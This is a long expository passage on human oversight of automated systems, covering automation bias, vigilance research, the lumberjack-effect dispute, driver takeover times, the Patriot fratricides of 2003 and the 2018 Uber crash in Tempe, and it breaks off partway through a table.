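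Elish doesn't claim that operators are blameless, and she accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable because machines can't answer to society in the same way. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

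Her evidence is a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, mostly in the United States. It concerns public blame rather than legal liability, and it cannot show how often operators take the blame unfairly. But she argues that public perceptions can influence formal investigations and the law. The pattern persisted after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, when attention quickly turned to the test driver.

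The AI Act could itself create moral crumple zones. The bank has to name competent overseers with authority to override the system, and its logs may show which officer approved a given refusal. If she has also completed a course on automation bias, the bank can argue that she knew the danger, though none of these records would show that she had only two minutes for the case.

### Evidence, staff and shared liability

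Defenders of mandatory oversight can accept much of this criticism and ask for better rules. Green proposes that agencies test their planned oversight and show evidence that it works before they adopt an algorithm. The public would then review the agencies' justification. Once the algorithm is in use, agencies would track how people override it.

The bank could first test its officers on past applications for which it knows the right decision. It would show them a mixture of correct and deliberately altered scores at the normal pace of work. It must count both the wrong scores they catch and the correct scores they override. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong. The officers catch 30 of them but also overturn 4 per cent of the 950 correct ones, which adds 38 mistakes. The bank ends up with 58 wrong decisions, compared with 50 without the officers' review.

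The number of altered scores also affects how precisely the bank can estimate the success rate. An officer who catches 15 of 20 has a measured rate of 75 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 51 to 91 per cent. If the bank uses 200 altered scores and its officers catch 150, the range narrows to about 68 to 81 per cent.

People also check more carefully when they know someone is testing them, so the bank can occasionally mix altered scores into the daily work, provided it intercepts those cases before it wrongly refuses a real applicant. It can also record how long officers spend on each file and how many refusals customers successfully contest. A low override rate alone proves nothing, for the same reason that the 980 refusals prove nothing.

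It is uncertain whether regulators will ask for such results, because Articles 14 and 26 contain no test or pass mark. Practitioners already advise firms to collect evidence. According to an IAPP commentary written before the Omnibus changed the dates, deployers can expect to have to show how they use, monitor, log and escalate each system. Such evidence would document that oversight took place, but the bank would need a test with known errors to find out whether the oversight worked.

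If officers do well in the bank's test at eight minutes per application and badly at two, the bank can calculate how many officers it needs. At eight minutes each, 240 applications take 32 hours, which is a full day's work for four officers without breaks. If that is too expensive, the bank could use the system for fewer decisions or improve it until fewer cases need review. If it assigned all 240 to one officer for the day, that officer would have only two minutes for each, and oversight would be as weak as it was in the test.

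Shared liability would give providers a reason to make checking easier. The SCHUFA ruling already extends duties beyond the bank that uses a score to the company that produces it. But if the provider alone had to pay for every error, the bank would have less reason to employ enough officers. It seems fairer to divide responsibility by what each party controlled. The provider would be responsible for a score that nobody could interpret, and the bank for a workload that left no time to read the applicant's letter. An officer who had the time, read the letter and ignored it would still be responsible.

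## Does human attention get worse as automation rises?

A firm that pays someone to oversee an AI system relies on her to notice its errors. Sceptics think she becomes less likely to notice them as the system does more. Experiments partly support this view, since people in laboratory tasks generally cope less well with a failure if the automation was doing more of the work beforehand. Researchers dispute whether the same is true of experts in realistic settings, and a poor response to a failure doesn't by itself show that someone had stopped paying attention.

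Suppose the clerk checks 1,000 payments, ten of which are wrong. If she catches 90 per cent of the errors, one wrong payment gets through. If she catches 50 per cent, five do, and at $8,400 each the loss rises from $8,400 to $42,000. Her manager may not notice the change because, assuming she never stops a correct payment, the share of payments she judges correctly falls only from 99.9 to 99.5 per cent.

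As with the self-driving cars, worse checking increases losses only if the system's own errors don't fall enough to make up for it.

### Long watches and rare errors

People detect less the longer they keep watch. This effect, called the vigilance decrement, is one of the oldest findings about monitoring. Canellas and Haga trace the warning that people cannot monitor for long periods to a 1951 report on air navigation by the psychologist Paul Fitts. Bainbridge's limit of about half an hour comes from experiments of the same period. In a typical test, a person watches a display where nearly every event looks the same and reports the few that differ.

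Researchers still disagree about what declines. Suppose a clerk checking payments feels some suspicion about each one, stronger on average for the wrong ones, and queries a payment when her suspicion passes a certain threshold. If she starts to miss more errors, it may be because wrong payments stand out less to her, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or they may stand out as much as before, but she has raised her threshold, which is a shift in response bias.

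To tell whether the clerk has lost sensitivity or raised her threshold for querying, a firm has to count the correct payments she queries as well as the errors she catches. Suppose that in her first batch of 1,000 payments she catches nine of the ten errors and also queries 50 of the 990 correct payments. In a later batch she catches only five errors. If she has lost sensitivity but is as willing to query as before, she will still query about 50 correct payments. If only her threshold has risen, she will query about two. These figures assume, as the standard model does, that suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for correct and incorrect payments.

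Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that the vigilance decrement does not consistently come from a loss of sensitivity, and supported this with a new kind of vigilance task. Fraulini et al. (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, replied that the task was unsuitable for measuring changes in sensitivity and bias. They also said Thomson and colleagues had neglected individual differences and research on expectancy, the idea that people adjust to how often they expect a signal. The dispute matters to employers because rest may restore a tired clerk's sensitivity without necessarily changing what she expects to find.

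Rare errors are easy to miss even for someone who is fully alert. Researchers on visual search call this the low-prevalence effect, meaning that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are scarce. Part of it follows from the mathematics of a sensible threshold. The clerk should query a payment if it looks at least *R* times as typical of a wrong payment as of a correct one, where

*R* = (correct payments ÷ wrong payments) × (cost of a needless query ÷ cost of a missed error).

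Suppose she is as sensitive to errors as she was in her first batch and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If half of all payments are wrong, *R* is 1 and she misses about 7 per cent of the errors. If one payment in 100 is wrong, *R* is 99 and she misses about 54 per cent. Her eyesight and concentration are the same in both cases, but she has more reason to doubt her suspicions in the second, since most payments that look odd to her are fine.

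But a missed error is worse for the firm than a needless query. If a needless query delays a payment and costs $50, while a missed error costs $8,400, *R* falls to 0.59. The clerk should then query about 100 of the 990 correct payments, and she would miss only 5 per cent of the errors. A clerk who misses half of the errors is using a threshold that suits someone for whom a delay and a lost payment are equally serious. They may be about equally serious for her if suppliers complain about every delay and nobody discovers a missed error until the annual audit.

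Better automation makes errors rarer, which tends to make overseers require stronger evidence before they flag one. This would happen even if they trusted the system no more than before and never got tired.

### Reliable systems and competing tasks

Complacency depends on the system's record, unlike the vigilance decrement, which depends on time spent watching. A clerk who starts her shift fresh can be complacent from the first invoice if the agent has been right for months. People often miss a reliable system's first failure but are more likely to catch later ones.

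Complacency is hard to study because real overseers may wait a year for a failure, while most experiments include several in one session, and a participant who has just seen one is watching for the next. Canellas and Haga cite a 1996 experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman that tested people with a single failure, and conclude that people are ineffective at watching for conditions the automation can't handle.

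Research on driving gives some support to Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, compares cars that control only their speed and distance with cars that also steer. With either system, drivers who take up other tasks are less aware of the traffic than they are in manual driving. A driver using cruise control still has to attend to the road, however, while the driver of a highly automated car can look at something else. This evidence suggests that higher automation frees people to move their attention, and that where they move it depends on what else there is to do.

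Findings on partly automated driving are less consistent. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found a marked increase in glances away from the road. Because of this disagreement, Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to combine the findings in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

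Drivers may look away because they misunderstand their job. Canellas and Haga quote a survey of 1,212 owners of such cars, in which drivers were willing to look away or do other things. The researchers thought this might show that the drivers did not realise they had to stay attentive. A driver who wrongly believes that the car will watch the road may be perfectly able to pay attention.

Automation can also direct attention to the wrong place. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a simulated air traffic control task in which participants had a simple aid that highlighted aircraft and a second aid with a higher degree of automation. They were worse at detecting the second aid's failures when the highlighting failed too, which suggests that they relied on the highlights to decide where to look. This habit could help them catch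 the second aid's mistakes when the highlighting worked, which was most of the time.

Some people stay too involved when automation is very capable. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which the automation far exceeded the participants' own abilities. They felt that they contributed too little and tended to intervene more often than necessary. In an accounts department, one clerk might therefore stop checking a very good agent while another holds up correct payments to feel useful.

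### The trade-off between routine work and failures

These mechanisms suggest that more automation makes people worse overseers, but testing this requires experiments that compare several levels. Endsley and Kiris ran one in 1995 and concluded that an intermediate level was best for keeping people aware and able to resume the task. In Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, however, people's awareness tended to improve as automation rose, though they also reported a higher workload, which automation is supposed to reduce.

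In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a general pattern they found in 2014 by combining 18 experiments. They call it the lumberjack effect, by comparison with taller trees, which fall harder. As the degree of automation (DOA) rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people lose situation awareness and perform worse after a failure.

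The 2014 analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results, and measured how well the two orders agreed. A correlation of +1 means every step up in automation came with a better result, −1 means every step up came with a worse one, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
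|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The pattern was strongest in six experiments that compared automation which only gathers or analyses information with automation which also selects an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A plausible reason is that people who have to choose an action must work out why it is right, which keeps them familiar with the situation. The invoice agent is only analysing information when it reports that an invoice doesn't match its order, but it is selecting an action when it recommends that the clerk pay the invoice anyway.

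This result has greatly influenced advice to designers, but the figure of −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, since the others did not measure manual performance after a breakdown. The method also treats every statistically significant difference alike, so a loss of two seconds counts as much as a loss of two minutes. The correlations therefore show how regularly performance falls as automation rises, but designers can't use them to work out how far it falls.

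They also don't measure attention directly. When automation breaks down, it stops and the person has to do the task by hand, so she knows that something is wrong. The clerk's hardest problem is an agent that keeps working but pays the wrong supplier. Situation awareness is closer to what she needs, but the evidence on it is mixed. Five of the 11 experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

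### The experiment in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students. They see little sign of the trade-off in those four. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. However, one of the four had six participants and another had three at each level of automation, so those two could easily have missed a real effect.

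Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on experts. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. They worked manually and at three degrees of automation, with a computer system that helped them test the plant's pressure relief system. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning found none of the expected effects on workload or on how well the crews handled a failure.

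Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect, because a valve failed to close while the computer system that guided the crews kept working. A working aid should help people deal with a faulty valve, whatever the aid's degree of automation. A proper test would require the aid itself to stop or give wrong instructions. This is a fair point about the theory, but it matters less to an employer, because an overseer also has to notice faults in the equipment and data around the automation. For example, if someone has altered the supplier database, a clerk may pay a fraudster even though the agent followed its rules perfectly.

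The objection to the measure of awareness is more damaging. Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators how important various measurements were, but Wickens and colleagues argue that someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators also answered after each scenario had ended, when they might already have worked out what had happened, so their answers may not show what they noticed during it.

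Wickens and colleagues also found support for their view in operators' reports of more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports less weight because performance had not changed. People can misjudge their own awareness, but experienced operators may also notice, before anything goes wrong, that they have less capacity in reserve.

The experiment had only eight crews and did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question remains open for complex workplaces. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning still warn designers that evidence for this effect is lacking in such settings.

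Both sides have a point. A weak test that finds no effect barely changes the strength of the earlier evidence, but that evidence came mainly from students. Designers can reasonably treat the trade-off as a risk to check for in their own system, but they have less reason to rely on it as a law for predicting how an expert will perform.

Other studies of demanding control work also disagree. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based nuclear procedures. At the high level of automation, operators performed well with less mental workload, but their situation awareness was lower. This fits the lumberjack effect better than Jamieson and Skraaning's result does, although they also studied nuclear procedures. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that workload fell as automation rose in a complex control task, even during disruptions. Performance varied least between people at the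 highest level. This is evidence that automation helps when the work is disrupted, but it doesn't show what happens when the automation itself fails.

### Attention, trust or skill?

The clerk may miss an error because she didn't look at the account number, because she saw that it was new but assumed the agent had checked it, or because she has forgotten how to check it herself. These are failures of attention, trust and skill, and different changes affect each one. She can become attentive again as soon as someone takes away her other tasks, and she can stop trusting the agent after it makes one embarrassing mistake. Skill usually takes practice to rebuild, and she will lack it even on a day when the agent is switched off and she has nothing else to do.

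In a survey reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, pilots called the loss of traditional flying skills a significant issue in daily flying in 33 per cent of 105 responses. One pilot reported relying more on the automation as flying by hand became rarer. Another said that when the automation goes wrong, most pilots have relaxed too much to know exactly where they are, which is a problem of attention or trust. The survey records what pilots believe about themselves and their colleagues, so it can't show how much skill they have lost or whether the loss caused any errors.

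Laboratory experiments reveal little about skill loss, because a student who practises a task for a few hours and then watches a computer do it has little skill to lose. Skill loss therefore probably doesn't explain most of the lumberjack effect, and these experiments may understate the effect of automation on someone who relies on it for ten years.

The distinction is especially important in medicine, where a doctor may use an aid with some patients and work without it on others. Wickens and colleagues give the example of a navigation aid for surgeons. The lumberjack effect predicts that a more automated aid will make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but will have worse consequences if it fails. A surgeon could do badly after a failure because she had stopped looking, trusted the aid for too long, or lost the skill to navigate without it.

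A hospital could separate these causes with the radiologist who uses an aid to find tumours. Suppose she finds 90 of 100 tumours before the hospital introduces the aid. After a year with it, she reads equally difficult scans with the aid switched off and finds 80. She also reads a set with the aid switched on but silent about the tumours, and finds 50. The figures are invented, but the comparisons would work with real ones:

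- The first ten she loses suggest a loss of skill, because the aid was off. The hospital should also test colleagues who never used it, in case they got worse too.
- The other 30 are tumours she can find alone but misses when the aid is running. If an eye tracker shows that she never looked at 18 of them, attention is the likely cause.
- She looked at the remaining 12 and still passed the scans. This fits automation bias, with the aid's silence counting as advice, though people can also look straight at something and not take it in.

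The hospital would have to spread the aid's silent failures over many months and make sure another doctor read those scans in time. If the aid missed 100 tumours in a week, the doctor being tested would notice and stop trusting it, and the test would measure how she behaves with a system she knows is broken.

### Office work and language models

Vu and colleagues ask how much of this research applies to offices. They reviewed 52 papers from *Human Factors*, the leading journal in the field, and observed that the research mostly concerns tasks that combine perception and movement, often in emergencies. Findings about plane crashes and nuclear accidents may not apply to a department that processes orders. They do think skill decay is relevant there, because people who leave a process to software gradually forget how the process works.

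A ten-second lapse in attention is usually harmless for an office clerk checking invoices, because each invoice stays on the screen and she can go back to it the next day. But she may get less feedback than a pilot about how well she is checking. A pilot whose plane drifts off course soon sees other signs that something is wrong, while a wrong payment may produce no sign until a supplier complains.

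According to *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026), generative AI automates all four stages of a task at once, from gathering information to acting. If a manager asks a chatbot whether to change suppliers, it may collect the prices, compare them, recommend a supplier and write the letter. Automating all four stages goes well past the boundary at which the lumberjack effect was strongest, so the laboratory results would predict a large loss of awareness.

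The commentary treats that prediction as an open question. It argues that researchers established the classic effects only with trained operators in limited domains, whereas nearly a billion people now use generative AI, many of them without training. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students with only a few hours of training, though. The point about limited domains is stronger, because participants knew what the task was and could learn what a correct result looked like. A manager who asks a chatbot about employment law in a country where she has never worked may read the whole answer skeptically and still be unable to find the mistake. She never had the knowledge needed to check it, which is different from losing attention or skill because of automation. Without the chatbot, she would probably have asked a lawyer.

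### What would settle the disagreement

The two sides in the control-room dispute have together described most of the experiment they need. Professionals would do their ordinary work at two or more degrees of automation. Researchers would measure routine performance and the response to a failure, and would ask participants about the current state of the process while they worked. They would test failures of the aid separately from faults in the equipment or data around it. Each participant would have other work to do and would face only one failure, without warning.

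The last condition means the experiment needs many crews. Jamieson and Skraaning could learn more from eight crews by having each one work at every degree of automation, but a failure can surprise each crew only once, so researchers would need a separate group for each degree. If 90 per cent of crews handle the failure well with little automation and 50 per cent do with a lot, about 20 crews in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If performance drops only from 90 to 80 per cent, each group needs about 200 crews, and no nuclear operator is likely to provide 400 crews for a study.

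A large accounts department could run a similar test more cheaply. It would randomly assign 400 clerks to two versions of the same agent, one that only flags mismatched invoices and one that also recommends whether to pay. After several months of normal work, it would put one wrong invoice in each clerk's queue. Neither version would flag the invoice, and the second would recommend paying it. The department would tell the bank to block the payment. The software would record whether each clerk opened the purchase order before deciding.

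If clerks who received recommendations missed many more of these invoices, the trade-off would hold for people doing their own jobs. The records would also help explain the misses by showing whether a clerk never opened the order or read it and followed the recommendation anyway. If both groups caught about the same share, the experiment would rule out a large effect in this kind of work, though it could still miss a drop of a few percentage points.

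## How much time does a person need to take over?

In experiments, drivers usually take control back from an automated car about three seconds after it alerts them, but some need more than 20. A takeover succeeds only if the driver finishes it in the time available, so designers have to plan for slow drivers as well as typical ones.

### From the request to stable control

Suppose a driver is reading a message on her phone while her Level 3 car drives itself at 120 km/h. Roadworks close her lane ahead, and the car asks her to take over. She then has to:

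1. notice the request
2. look back at the road, put the phone down and reach for the wheel
3. understand the situation, such as which lane is closed and whether a lorry is beside her
4. decide whether to brake or change lanes
5. brake or steer
6. regain stable control, so that the car no longer swerves or brakes harshly

These steps overlap, since she can reach for the wheel while still working out where the lorry is. Takeover time ends when step 5 begins. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that researchers often set that moment at the first steering movement of more than 2 degrees or the first press of more than 10 per cent on the brake pedal.

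Takeover times from different studies may not be comparable, because the term has two meanings. Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) point out in *When terminology hinders research* that an influential 2013 paper used "take-over time" for the length of warning the car gives, whereas later work mostly uses it for the time the driver takes to respond. A "seven-second takeover time" could therefore refer to either.

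A driver gets her hands back on the wheel before she understands the traffic around her. Reaching for the wheel is much the same movement whatever the traffic. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time people took to get physically ready hardly changed from one situation to another. The time they take to act deliberately does change. In one experiment in the paper's tables, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

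A sensor in the steering wheel can detect a driver's hands but not whether she has seen a lorry. ISO acknowledges a similar difficulty when a driver hands control to the car. She stops driving physically when her hands and feet leave the controls, but it is less obvious when she stops mentally. Under the definition in TS 8200, a transfer of control can also be complete before the person understands what is happening.

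The last step also takes time. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from Level 2 cars on real roads. They looked closely at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They measured time to collision, the time until the two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, its lowest value was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after control passed to them.

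These drivers did not necessarily make matters worse, because the gap was already shrinking and braking takes a moment to reverse that. But a safety system that stops monitoring as soon as the driver has control would miss the most dangerous second.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest summary of the experiments. The 129 studies it covers had 4,556 participants and reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Individual drivers vary more than this because each average combines the times of a group.

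The table gives the average differences between conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request to take over instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |

Drivers take over more slowly when the situation is less urgent. Across all the studies, the average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the difference between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare checks her mirrors and adjusts her seat before she takes the wheel. Short takeover times can therefore be a sign of danger, and in several experiments hurried drivers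 braked or steered too hard.

A driver holding a phone takes over more slowly, partly because she has to put it down. ISO adds that if she keeps holding it, she steers with one hand and less accurately. Tasks that occupy only the mind seem to slow drivers less. Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between mentally demanding tasks and takeover time, and *When Context Dominates* (2026) reports that neither a conversation nor a memory task significantly changed how long drivers took to carry out a takeover. But a driver deep in conversation may start braking just as soon as an undistracted one and still fail to notice a lorry nearby.

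Practice makes the overall average takeover time shorter than it should be. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. A driver who has to take over only twice a year will respond more like a participant doing it for the first time.

Most experiments also create an emergency, whereas a driver leaving a motorway at her usual exit is in no hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied unhurried takeovers with 26 drivers in a simulator, who either watched the system or read a newspaper. The readers took longer to take over, and their times varied more. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers' times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton warn that giving drivers seven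 seconds' notice, as some emergency experiments do, could make them swerve or brake harshly when there is no need to rush them.

### Simulators and real roads

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People may respond more slowly in a simulator because nobody can get hurt, or faster because they know they are in an experiment about taking over.

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared takeover times on the road and in a simulator. Twelve drivers used a Tesla with Autopilot on English motorways, and 26 used the simulator. Both groups received the same kind of unhurried request to take over. The median takeover time was 3.08 seconds on the road (range 1.21 to 15.41) and 4.56 seconds in the simulator (range 1.97 to 25.75).

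The road may explain only part of this gap. Simulator drivers had to press a button on a central screen to take over, while Tesla drivers could brake or steer. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra driver training for insurance reasons, and a safety driver sat beside them. In both settings, a request came 30 to 45 seconds after the last change of control, so nobody had time to become absorbed in a film.

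Eriksson and colleagues also report a strong correlation between road and simulator times and conclude that simulators are valid for comparing conditions. However, they sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before correlating them, and two sorted lists nearly always correlate strongly. The result suggests that the two distributions have a similar shape, but it can't show that someone who is slow in a simulator is also slow on a motorway.

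Professional test drivers are faster still. Google reported that its drivers took over in an average of 0.84 seconds across 272 failures of its prototypes on public roads. Those drivers were at work and watching for trouble, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a customer reading a newspaper would take over.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

A takeover succeeds if the driver's takeover time plus the time needed for the manoeuvre is shorter than the time budget. The average total time is a poor guide to how often drivers miss this limit. If the budget is five seconds, and half the drivers need one second in total while the other half need seven, the mean is four seconds, which is within the budget, even though half the drivers are late.

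Takeover times are usually skewed, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution, has this shape. The following example is illustrative. It assumes a median takeover time of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale. The share of drivers who have not acted after *t* seconds is then

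1 − Φ(ln(*t* ÷ 2.7) ÷ 0.6),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The last column assumes that there is a stationary obstacle at the end of the budget and that the driver brakes at 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. She needs 93 metres to stop from 120 km/h, and the car would cover that distance in 2.8 seconds at full speed. She therefore has to start braking at least 2.8 seconds before the budget ends.

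| Time budget | Distance at 120 km/h | Drivers who have not acted in time | Drivers who cannot stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 167 m | 15% | 63% |
| 7 s | 233 m | 5.6% | 23% |
| 10 s | 333 m | 1.5% | 5% |
| 15 s | 500 m | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Some drivers who brake too late could still steer round the obstacle, and a car that starts braking when it issues the request gives every driver more time. But for drivers who have to stop, the failure rate at 10 seconds is more than three times what a designer would estimate by counting only late responses.

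Allowing for the slowest few drivers takes much more time. Under the same assumptions, the car must give 17 seconds of warning, or about 575 metres of road, for only one driver in 1,000 to be still inactive when the time runs out. For one in 10,000, it must give 25 seconds, or about 840 metres. The car would have to recognise the problem from that distance, even around bends and in rain.

Speeding up slow drivers can help more than shortening the median takeover time. If a better alarm shortens the median from 2.7 to 2.4 seconds, the share of drivers who have not acted after 10 seconds falls from 1.5 to 0.9 per cent. If the median stays the same but a ban on handheld phones cuts the logarithmic standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.5, the share falls to 0.4 per cent.

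The slowest drivers may take longer than the formula suggests. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted their 520 averages well, but it may not fit individual drivers. Studies also tend to leave out people who never responded, and a curve fitted to alert volunteers can't predict how many drivers will fall asleep. For reasons like these, Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget.

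Other studies do recommend a time budget, and those tabulated by Liang and colleagues suggest between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, they allow a buffer of 6 seconds beyond a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This buffer partly reflects which budgets the experimenters chose to test. In eight of the 11 studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so testing longer budgets might have led to a longer recommendation.

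A longer budget also has a drawback, because drivers may take a request that comes long before any visible problem for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer to it. A driver with a phone in her hand would get an earlier request than one who is watching the road. This works for events that can be predicted miles in advance, such as a motorway exit, but not for a mattress that falls off a lorry 100 metres ahead.

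### When the driver does not respond

UN Regulation No. 157, which sets conditions for approving Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, requires the car to stop itself if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The car keeps driving after it issues this request, called a transition demand, and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still has not taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, generally braking at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may start this manoeuvre at once.

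For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand to take over early enough to stop by itself before reaching it. At 120 km/h the car covers 333 metres in the 10 seconds the driver has to take over and another 139 while it brakes, so it must issue the demand at least 472 metres ahead. For an unplanned event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, and it must handle an imminent collision itself.

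In the illustrative example, the 1.5 per cent of drivers who have not acted after 10 seconds would then be in a stopped car instead of a crash. That is much better, although a car stopped in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it. The 10 seconds are also only the minimum wait before the manoeuvre, and a driver may still not understand the situation by then.

Level 3 cars were still rare at the start of 2026. The regulation originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. Mercedes-Benz got approval for Drive Pilot in 2021 and later raised its top speed in Germany from 60 to 95 km/h. In January 2026, however, the German press reported that Mercedes was leaving the system out of the revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs. China, by contrast, approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for use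 on certain roads at up to 50 and 80 km/h. At low speeds a car can stop within a short distance, so it depends less on how quickly its driver responds.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Air defence crews cannot count on a safe stop, because an incoming missile keeps approaching while they decide. The US Patriot system tracks objects by radar, classifies them and, in automatic mode, fires unless the crew vetoes it. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board. On 2 April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

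In the first case, the system classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw that label on a track heading towards them and received no valid reply from the electronic identification equipment that should have marked the aircraft as friendly. Their battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had.

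The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. That is much longer than a driver's ten seconds, but they had little to check the label against. The board criticised the classification criteria as too broad and noted that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. It thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew couldn't know that, and waiting could have killed them if the label had been right.

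The Defense Science Board, which examined Patriot's performance in the war, also found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. It counted about 41,000 coalition flights against nine engagements with ballistic missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that the system mistook only one coalition flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms alongside nine correct warnings, so almost a third of its warnings would be wrong.

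After the Tornado was lost, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which should have given crews more time. But according to later accounts of the F/A-18 incident, a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the system, still in automatic mode, fired. The officer had apparently meant to prepare for a decision, but the order removed the last obstacle to a launch. The British inquiry recommended reviewing the classification criteria, the rules for opening fire and crew training, and the Defense Science Board called for more operator control over the system's major actions.

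### Software agents

A driver still has some time to react when a car signals for a takeover, but a person supervising a software agent may have none. If the invoice agent sends a batch of 171 payments by instant transfer and then reports that one looks odd, the money has gone before the clerk opens the message, however quickly the clerk responds.

The firm then sets her time budget, either by delaying the action or by making it reversible. Suppose the agent holds each doubtful payment and alerts her. Office workers may take minutes or hours to respond, because they may be at lunch or in a meeting, so assume her response time has a median of 20 minutes and a logarithmic standard deviation of 1. If the agent pays after an hour unless she objects, about 14 per cent of these payments go out before she has responded. With a four-hour hold, about 0.6 per cent do. These numbers are invented too,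 and they leave out the time she needs to check the invoice.

When an action is reversible, a person has time to correct it afterward. If an agent deletes customer records that the database keeps recoverable for 30 days, the clerk has 30 days to notice and restore them. But a customer may call on the second day, while the records are missing, and the clerk may not discover the loss until the 31st, when it is too late to restore them. Some actions cannot be reversed at all. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, the firm cannot take back the copy it sent.

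Delaying every action would take away much of the speed the firm bought the agent for. It makes more sense to let the agent read, sort and draft without waiting, and to delay only actions that nobody can undo, such as an instant transfer.

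## Can a system keep its human monitor attentive?

Extra time helps a monitor only if she notices that something is wrong. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed, but she was looking down at her phone.

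### The crash in Tempe

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
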